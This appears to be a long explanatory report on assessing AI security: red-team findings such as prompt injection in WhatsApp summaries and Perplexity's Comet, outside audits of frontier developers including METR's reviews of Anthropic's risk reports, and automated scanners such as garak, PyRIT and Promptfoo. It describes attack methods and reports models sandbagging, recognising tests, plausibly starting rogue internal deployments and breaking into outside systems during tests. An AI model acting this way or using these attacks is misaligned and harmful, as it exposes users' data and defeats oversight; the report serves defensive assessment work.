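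Bakos Lang and colleagues found a prompt injection flaw in group chats. Someone who joins a group late may be unable to see earlier messages, but can still post text that changes the summary the model writes for another member. That text could make the model add a link containing some of the earlier messages. If the other member clicked the link, the attacker would receive those messages. Meta prevented this leak by making links in summaries unclickable, though the model could still be manipulated.

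Meta left eight of Trail of Bits' findings unresolved, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each. It only partly resolved two high-severity findings. For example, outsiders still could not rebuild all the software from its source code to check that it matched what Meta was running. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens with the statement that Meta patched several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, and gives the full count only much later. Anyone relying on an assessment should therefore read its table of fixes as well as its summary.

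### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the same kind of request in an image. If the support agent accepts photos of broken kettles, its testers should try writing instructions on the photos.

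They also advise testers to attack the whole system. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. A second injection got the product to write a script that called those functions, and running the script gave the team private user data. In another case, the main weakness was in a video-processing service rather than the model. The service used an outdated component, so a specially made video file could give an attacker access to internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network.

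Testers can save time by choosing attacks that suit the model's abilities. A large model may follow instructions hidden in an encoding that a smaller one cannot read, so that attack is probably not worth trying on the smaller model. Ordinary use is worth testing too, because some failures involve no malice. For example, a customer who writes about two orders in one email might get a refund for the wrong one.

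The team uses software to send large numbers of attacks and estimate how often they work, but relies on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and judge specialised content. It recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, and warns that securing an AI system is never finished. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Developers should also assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output.

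Microsoft drew these conclusions about its own products, and the paper does not measure how many flaws the team missed. The models of 2024 are also long out of date. The advice about outdated components and excessive permissions is less dated because it doesn't depend on how well a model resists attack.

### What the fee buys besides a list of flaws

Good specialists can tell a client which problems matter in its particular design. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider prompt injection a serious risk to WhatsApp's summaries because the model had no access to sensitive functions and the worst likely result was a wrong summary. The same weakness would be serious in the support agent, which can pay out money, even though a list of successful injections would look much the same for both products.

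The client also gets proof of what an attacker could do. The Comet testers showed Perplexity a working attack for stealing a user's emails, which is harder to dismiss than a warning that the assistant sometimes obeyed web pages. The demonstration also gives engineers a specific sequence of steps to block.

The most valuable advice may address a cause shared by several flaws. Trail of Bits advertises fixes that remove a whole class of bugs, and TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* promises to correct the cause of a weakness. Those are sales claims, but the WhatsApp work gives an example. Two of the high-severity flaws arose because the protected machine trusted data that its fingerprint did not cover. Trail of Bits advised developers to treat all such data as hostile. It also said that developers would have found many of the flaws if they had tested what happens when a component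 misbehaves.

Assessors might similarly tell the shop that its tools carry out any request from the model without checking it. This flaw would explain the unchecked refund and the broad lookup, and knowing about it would help the shop avoid repeating it in its next tool.

### What an assessment can miss

Specialists run out of time, and Bakos Lang and colleagues say that no such review could be exhaustive even with more days. Hess and colleagues did not attempt physical tampering, review third-party software or fully analyse the open-source code that ran the model. IOActive's *The State of AI* (2026) reports that clients want more frequent tests of more of their products, but that their budgets have not grown enough to cover them. IOActive sells testing and would benefit from larger budgets, though its account is plausible. The shop can use the days it buys better by having testers start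 with the worst harms. It should also ask for a list of what they tested and what they skipped, so that nobody assumes an untested part is secure.

The result also depends on who does the work. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined published cases and research and warned against treating red teaming as a cure for every risk. The WhatsApp reviews show how much two competent teams can differ:

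| Flaw in the WhatsApp system | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The app believed a processor's claim to have up-to-date firmware | High | Low |
| The fingerprint did not cover a settings file | High | Low |
| Approval of old software never expired | Informational | Medium |
| Meta could give a chosen user a different encryption key and so identify that user's requests | Medium | Medium |

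Different rating systems explain part of this. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, while NCC Group combines impact and ease of exploitation into one rating. But the teams also saw different dangers in the settings file. NCC Group described undetected changes to network addresses and ports, while Trail of Bits explained how to run a malicious program through it. NCC Group had nearly twice as much time, so extra days would not necessarily have removed the difference.

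A client can reduce this problem by asking for impact and difficulty as separate ratings, with a description of the attack behind them. A second tester should look independently at the most dangerous parts, such as the refund tool. (Whether people find more than machines is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

Exclusions are easy to overlook. Someone who read only the Trail of Bits report might be reassured by the lack of prompt injection findings, although the team had not tested for prompt injection. Meta had another firm to cover it. Next to each exclusion, the shop should write who else will test it or who has accepted the risk.

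Outsiders often cannot check any of this, because the client usually controls who sees the report. Trail of Bits published its WhatsApp report at Meta's request. The firm's public account of the Comet test came out ten months later and does not give the number of days or the severity of the findings. A client that wants to reassure its customers can agree with the assessor in advance on a public version that gives the dates, scope, exclusions, number of findings at each severity and status of the fixes.

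An assessment covers one version of a product. Between the Trail of Bits review and the retest, Meta replaced the software that ran its model. That resolved a finding about model files that could contain hidden code, but some of the reviewed software was no longer in use. The fix reviews took five engineer-days in total, which left little time to examine the replacement.

Perplexity's Comet browser had more visible problems. Perplexity's security lead credited Trail of Bits with helping to close gaps before launch. About a month later, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported another prompt injection flaw. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the research. Tom's Hardware reported that an attacker could use a malicious Reddit post to take over the Perplexity account of a user who asked for a summary. In October 2025, Brave found that Comet would also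 follow nearly invisible instructions in screenshots, according to PPC Land. The public accounts do not show whether the first testers missed these flaws or Perplexity introduced them later.

The shop's report should record the model version, system prompt, tools and permissions that the specialists tested. The shop should also decide beforehand which changes, such as letting the agent edit a delivery address, will require another test.

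## How are frontier AI developers assessed from outside?

The specialists who test the shop's support agent have to accept the rented model as it is. When the client trains the model, assessors can test the model itself, including versions that customers will never use, and they also examine the client company.

### What there is to examine

Many assessments start with dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. To find the most a model can do, assessors give it tools, repeat each task and try different instructions. They also need a version without safeguards, since refusals can hide what the model can do. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

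The assessors can then put the safeguards back and attack them. Many developers train a model to refuse and also add classifiers, separate programs that block suspicious inputs and outputs. Assessors who can switch the classifiers on and off can tell whether the model or a classifier stopped an attack. This matters because a model that relies on its classifiers is dangerous wherever the developer forgets to run them.

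Neither safeguard helps much once someone has stolen the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without classifiers and retrain it not to refuse. Testing how well the weights are protected is much like a conventional penetration test, except that it covers the developer's training systems and data centres. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

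Developers also use their models internally before release, often with wider permissions than the public product. The non-profit evaluator METR studied this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

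Some developers publish reports arguing that the risk from their models is low. An assessor can check whether the evidence supports the argument, preferably with access to the parts of the report that are not public.

### The assessors and who pays them

Two taxpayer-funded government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Government institutes have also had some of the deepest access. Brundage and colleagues mention trials in which the institutes could read internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

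METR examines how well models work on their own, whether they might act against their developers' wishes, and how companies argue that the risk is acceptable. It relies on donations and has historically accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but no payment for evaluations. SecureBio, another non-profit, specialises in biological risks. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people or secretly pursue their own goals.

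Commercial firms also carry out assessments. Gray Swan tests resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations, and the consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Such firms normally charge a fee, but most contracts are confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a particular assessor did. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models, which provides expertise but little independence.

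In a survey of the field as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. These evaluators concentrated on what models could do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. Few looked at safety culture or at how companies made decisions, and most assessments were one-off.

### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors may both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks sending prompts and the other a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. Each level adds to the access given at the level below.

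| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Some model internals, training logs, decision records, staff from several departments | All models, systems, decisions and relevant staff | Tamper-evident records, weights, training data and sites at short notice |
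| Methods | Private capability tests, limited red teaming, document review | Reruns of some company tests, extensive red teaming, checks that the audited model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams |
| Can detect | Capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
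| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the assessor must take on trust. Suppose a developer says it tested a model for biological risks before release and found nothing alarming. An AAL-1 assessor would read the company's account and run some tests. At AAL-2, the assessor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read the records of the release decision, but would still assume that the sample was representative and that nobody was lying.

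An AAL-3 assessor would be present when the company made the decision. The assessor would also use compute accounting, which adds up what the company's chips were doing, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the total. Someone could still tamper with the records, which AAL-4 is meant to catch by checking the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that the US and China might need such audits to confirm that each was keeping a safety agreement.

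They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment started soon.

### Why a good test of one model can mislead

An assessor can judge a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. One cause is that a developer has many models, which may include unfinished versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wide permissions. The assessor usually sees the flagship model, which is likely to be the best protected.

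Anthropic, for example, began releasing models in May 2025 with classifiers meant to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. During those eleven months, an assessor could have attacked the public product and accurately reported that its classifiers were effective, but readers of that report would not have learned that the contractor platforms lacked them.

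A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with harmless-looking pieces of the same job in several others, or an agent might combine permitted actions into a forbidden result. Assessors can also overestimate the risk from a worrying model, since strong outside controls may keep that risk low. Changes made after the test lead to further mistaken assessments.

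Security has the same problem. A developer may protect its public service well, with strong logins and good abuse monitoring, but leave exposed the servers that store the model weights, the company's most valuable asset. A test of the public service would miss that weakness.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of their paper's authors work at METR. In the review published on 20 October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it.

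Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. One section concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument there on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds. Any one of these would be reassuring if it were certain. To cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a model would need both bad aims and enough capability to act on them.

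Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than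 the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is probably the easiest of the three arguments for an outsider to check. If a model fails at a long, difficult task when openly asked to try, it would probably fail in secret too, unless it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). There is no equally direct test of its aims, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. But the capability argument weakens as models improve, and developers are spending heavily to improve them.

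Other METR reviews had different weaknesses. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody can have before release. Two months later, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research.

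In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have much deeper access than before, similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

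On 5 November METR published two reports from a high-access assessment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. For the second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

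So METR saw much more in November than it had for the October review, but its readers had to take more on trust.

### Too little time, and access that depends on goodwill

Few assessors work at the developer's office. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts.

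A seemingly generous rate limit can leave outside assessors with time for very few tasks. If four teams equally share a connection that accepts 60 requests a minute, each team can send 108,000 requests in five days. If an agent needs 500 requests to attempt a hacking task and the team repeats each task 20 times, each task takes 10,000 requests, so the team can finish only ten.

Good tests are also getting more expensive. Many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity benchmarks that the results are of little use, and larger benchmarks need more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying ten flaws for a benchmark would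 cost up to $1 million, before the cost of running it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short test periods, limited access and costly benchmarks all seemed to arise because developers take part voluntarily. Assessors need developers to let them in, so they "have to stay on their good side". Chan added that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, which makes a rushed test even harder to interpret.

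### The duty to isolate tests

Axios reported that models have broken into outside systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, and in each a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. An assessor therefore has a duty to third parties as well as to the client. The barrier should be in the network, where the model cannot change it, because telling the model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. Before each test, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment. People also need to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it.

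The contract should specify who checks that the test environment is isolated, particularly if one company builds the environment and another supplies the model. Checking takes up some of the few days available, but cutting it short is unwise because tests of hacking ability often run without the model's usual safeguards. Chan doubts that isolation can be enough on its own, since it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

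### Would accreditation help?

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for assessors and a new body to supervise them, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. This would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient assessor.

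It is hard to decide what an accredited assessor should be able to do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing personal views, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have assessors investigate the risk as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could draw their own conclusions and judge how good the assessors were.

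That is a strong objection to accrediting people to test for misalignment now, since a certificate would imply more knowledge than anyone has. It is weaker for assessing how well developers protect model weights, where assessors can draw on decades of conventional security testing, so accreditation could reasonably start there.

### Payment and the power to revoke access

Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. For example, all developers might contribute to a fund that an independent body could use to appoint assessors. An assessor would then have less reason to worry about losing the next contract.

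Developers can influence assessors by means other than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

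The last objection is the most serious, because a fund would not help an assessor who lost access to the developer's systems. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but METR's team works in its offices, on its equipment. Some practical dependence is hard to avoid when confidential material cannot leave the developer's premises. The contract can limit it by specifying in advance what the assessors may see and when the company may end their access. Brundage and colleagues also propose that when a developer withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Lawmakers could make access compulsory, which would be more effective than either measure.

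### Earlier access, secrecy and delay

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that testing just before public release comes too late, because a capable, misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Access during training would also ease the shortage of time, since the developer would have weeks or months to respond if assessors found a dangerous ability in a half-trained model. Assessors would have to repeat the important tests on the finished model, which may behave differently.

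Developers have a fair reason to worry about secrecy. Anthropic says some of its information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An assessor that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them and is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses.

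Companies already share secrets with outsiders when they negotiate mergers, often by letting a small separate team read them in an isolated environment. A more ambitious method lets the assessor run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The need for secrecy justifies redacting a training method more than it justifies hiding a conclusion. Redacting methods still has a drawback because, as Cotra points out, developers learn how to train and monitor models safely from what their rivals publish.

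The objection that audits delay releases is strongest against a long audit that begins when the model is finished. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-changing matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger shorter reviews. Only the tests that need the final model would then have to delay its release, and a developer that allows three days for them has chosen that limit.

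Cost is the weakest objection the largest developers can raise to outside audits. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that includes deals for $500 billion of computing. Anthropic's chief executive defended the deals as ordinary business. An audit costing $5 million a year would be 0.001% of that sum. A small developer could more reasonably object to the price. For large developers, qualified people are scarcer than money. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

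## How do automated scanners work, and what do their results show?

The online shop could run an automated scanner against its support agent overnight for less than an hour of a specialist's time would cost. The results might show that 4% of the attacks succeeded when the true rate is 1%, because the figure depends on which attacks the scanner sent, how often it repeated them and how it determined whether each one had worked.

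### One attack at a time

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a stranger can get another customer's address out of the agent. A typical scanner goes through these steps:

1. Take a goal, in this case the address of a customer who is not the sender.
2. Pick an attack from a stored list or have a language model write one, such as an email from a "courier" who needs to confirm where the kettle went.
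3. Perhaps transform the email by translating it, encoding it or turning the text into a picture.
4. Send it to the agent and collect the reply.
5. Have a judge decide whether the attack succeeded.
6. Record the email, the reply and the verdict.
7. Repeat the attack, move on to the next one, or write a new version that takes account of the reply.

At the end, the scanner reports the attack success rate.

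The judge can be a fixed rule, such as one that searches the reply for a postcode or counts every reply without the word "sorry" as a success. Rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same verdict on the same text, but a search for postcodes can't distinguish a customer's address from the shop's. The judge can also be a language model that is given the attack, the reply and written instructions. A model handles meaning better than a rule does, but it costs more and its mistakes are harder to predict.

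For some goals the shop can avoid both problems. It can put an invented address in a test account and search the replies for exactly that address. If the goal is a refund to a stranger's card, a few lines of code can check the test payment log.

### How garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo do it

The three best-known free tools follow the same steps under different names.

| Part of the loop | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
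|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and attack text | Probe | Dataset and attack | Plugin |
| Transformation or delivery | Buff | Converter | Strategy |
| Connection to the tested system | Generator | Target | Target |
| Judge | Detector | Scorer | Grader |
| Record | Report and hit log | Memory | Report |

garak has the largest ready-made stock of attacks. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, and it runs all the active ones unless the user selects some. Each probe comes with recommended detectors. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. It then prints how many replies were acceptable out of the total, so a result of 840/840 is a perfect score, although at five replies each it covers only 168 prompts. A separate hit log lists the attempts that exposed a weakness, and this is the file that the shop's engineers should open first.

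garak can also compare a result with those of other models. NVIDIA keeps a reference set of recent models in several sizes, with no more than two from any provider. A good relative score shows only that the system resisted an attack better than those models did, which is little comfort if they all resisted it badly.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the components for building attacks, which users can swap and combine. Microsoft's examples include converters that rephrase a prompt in 100 ways, turn it into a Word document or lay the text over an image. PyRIT can also send attacks to targets other than models. For example, it can imitate an indirect prompt injection by placing a hostile file in storage for a model to read later. The shop could do much the same with a test mailbox.

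In attacks that take several messages, PyRIT's scorer also determines when to stop. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that a verdict of "true" ends the attack immediately. A false positive can therefore make PyRIT miss an attack that would have succeeded. If the scorer wrongly marks the third message as a success, PyRIT never sends the fourth, which might have worked.

Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, starts from a description of the application. The shop would write that the agent answers customers' emails and issues refunds, and Promptfoo's cloud service would use AI models to write suitable attacks. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, if an attack fails, Promptfoo writes a follow-up based on the earlier attempts and continues until one works or it reaches a limit.

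Some of Promptfoo's plugins test whether an agent respects permissions, which matters more to the shop than whether the agent can be rude. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends three of them. One checks whether the agent applies the rules for each user's role, another tries to reach data that belongs to someone else, and the third tries to use functions that the user should not have. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, users can also give the grader sample replies marked as passes or failures. The shop could use these to show the grader in advance that giving a customer their own address is fine.

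### Scanners that read files

Other scanners inspect the parts that a company downloads or connects to its AI product, rather than sending attacks. Ideally, they do this before anyone uses those parts.

Model-file scanners look for hidden code. The shop rents its main model and never sees the file, but it might download a small free model to sort emails by topic. Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. Python's documentation warns against loading pickles from untrusted sources. A scanner reads the commands without running them and checks them against a list of dangerous ones, such as a command that starts another program. It can miss a dangerous command that isn't on the list. It also can't find the kind of hidden trigger that NIST warns about, because the trigger is in the model's weights, not in code. Choosing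 a file format that stores only numbers prevents hidden commands, but the weights can still contain a hidden trigger.

Tool-connection scanners examine the tools an agent is connected to. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to a model. The model reads each tool's description, so a dishonest supplier of a parcel-tracking tool could use the description to instruct the model to include the customer's full order history in every request. The scanner lists the connected tools and looks for such instructions, missing logins and unnecessarily wide permissions. Some connections change after approval, so it helps if the scanner also stores a fingerprint of each description and raises an alarm when one changes. Scanning the descriptions doesn't show what the supplier's server does with the data it receives.

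Add-on scanners check packages of written instructions, scripts or both that give an agent new abilities. The scanner searches the instructions for hidden commands and the scripts for passwords, downloads and attempts to send data elsewhere. An add-on can pass this check and then download its harmful part after installation. If the scanner uses a language model to read the package, the package can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the scanner.

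For the shop, these checks complement the attack emails. A file scan might catch a malicious parcel-tracking tool the day someone proposes it, but it will not show whether the agent follows instructions in a customer's email.

### A scan of the support agent on paper

Suppose the shop chooses eight attack types from Promptfoo's list: access to other customers' data, use of forbidden functions, bypassing role checks, hidden instructions, data theft through web content, leaks between sessions, unauthorised commitments and theft of the system prompt. Promptfoo generates five tests for each type by default. The shop sends each test ten times in its original form and ten times in each of two transformed versions.

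Each email will probably need more than one call to the agent's model. The model might choose to look up the order in the first call, decide on a refund in the second and write the reply in the third.

The shop can estimate its costs from a real scan. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the replies in a garak scan of up to 1,800 samples cost just under $15, and having the model Grok-4.1 judge them cost another $5.25. At 1,800 samples, that is about 0.8 cents per reply and 0.3 cents per verdict.

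| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 8 types × 5 tests | 40 |
| Different emails | 40 × 3 versions | 120 |
| Emails sent | 120 × 10 repeats | 1,200 |
| Calls to the agent's model | 1,200 × 3 | 3,600 |
| Calls to the judge | 1,200 × 1 | 1,200 |
| Cost of the agent's calls | 3,600 × $0.008 | $28.80 |
| Cost of the judge's calls | 1,200 × $0.003 | $3.60 |
| Total | | $32.40 |

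The shop would also pay for a few calls to write the attacks. The total could easily be several times higher with a more expensive model or longer texts. In Erez and colleagues' scan, a single attack type with long prompts made up almost half of the text the judge read. The shop's calls may be long too, because its agent reads an order record and passages from the help library with every email.

Attacks that adapt to the replies need more calls. NVISO cites research in which one such method took an average of 16.2 tries to break GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. If the shop allows 20 tries for each of the 40 original tests and runs the whole set three times, the scanner sends up to 2,400 emails. This takes up to 7,200 calls to the agent's model, 2,400 to the judge and 2,400 to a model that writes the attacks. If the attack-writing model costs as much per call as the agent's model, the bill is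 at most $84.

The shop will therefore spend more on setting up a safe copy of the agent and having somebody read the results than on model calls, whose cost doesn't limit a scan of this size.

### What a comparison found in 2024

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) presents what its Fujitsu team believed was the first hands-on comparison of these tools. The team ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models with about 5,000 attack prompts. All four scanners paired attacks with judges in the same basic way. garak and CyberSecEval judged responses mainly by matching text patterns, while PyRIT and Giskard mainly used language models.

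The team also labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to find out how often the scanners' judges were wrong. The results for jailbreaks against GPT-4o show how much the choice of scanner mattered:

| Scanner | Attack prompts of all kinds | Reported jailbreak success rate | Margin for judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | 49% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 330 | 9% | 8.9% |
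| Giskard | 190 | 8% | 3.1% |

Each scanner tested the same model, GPT-4o. Most of the gap is probably due to the different jailbreaks they sent, but a buyer who had seen only one of these reports would have formed a very different view of the model depending on which one it was.

garak had the most varied attacks but also the worst judge result, with an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. Some of the mistakes were crude. One rule treated any reply containing "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model announced that it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule looked for a label ending in a colon and missed a reply that had left the colon out. Judge models made subtler errors. One read a reply that first refused and then gave the requested advice anyway. It noticed the advice, but decided that any refusal meant the attack had failed.

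These numbers are out of date. At the time, garak had just over 20 attack-judge pairs, and PyRIT was at version 0.2 (it has since passed 1.2). The models are old too. But later studies have found the same weakness in the judges.

### Judges still make mistakes

Erez and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 comparison, tested garak again, keeping the attacks and replies the same and changing only the judge. For 25 types of attack on three models, they compared the verdicts of garak's own detectors, most of which were fixed rules, with those of Grok-4.1.

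The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 attack types, and for six types they disagreed more often than they agreed. One of these six tests whether a model goes along with false claims. They disagreed on 97% of the replies for that type, so its reported success rate depended almost entirely on the judge.

To find out which judge was better, the team had another model, GPT-5.2, check the replies to the 22 disputed types. garak's detectors agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 89%. These rates only approximate accuracy, because GPT-5.2 is itself a model. One researcher labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

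Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the team replaced the rules with a model for 17 of the 22 types. The original detectors did better on four types. Replacing only the worst few detectors raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents per scan. A vote among three judge models did slightly worse than the best one alone.

Other studies have compared judges' verdicts with people's. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled: a classifier trained for this job and three small, older chat models. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for PyRIT's judges, including two ways of using GPT-4o. One counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while the other counts only replies that achieve the attacker's goal.

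| Judge | Share of real successes caught | Share of flags that were right | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (HarmBench) | 97% | 84% | Gao |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | Gao |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | Gao |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | Gao |
| GPT-4o, "did it refuse?" | 96% | 76% | Microsoft |
| GPT-4o, "was the goal achieved?" (best setting) | 70% | 89% | Microsoft |

The first column of figures is known as recall and the second as precision. The two GPT-4o rows show how the question affects the errors. A harmless reply about the weather is not a refusal, so it would count as a successful attack under the first question. It would not under the second, but that question misses more of the real successes. The Qwen models' very low scores may be partly due to Gao's instructions, which Gao did not tune, and a current frontier model should score higher.

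Even a stronger judge can miss many successful attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked an automated judge against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate was highest in biology, at 33%. Some of these apparent mistakes may have been human errors, because the labellers knew red teaming but were not experts in the subjects. RAND has found that an automated grader with a single rubric sometimes matches or beats non-expert graders.

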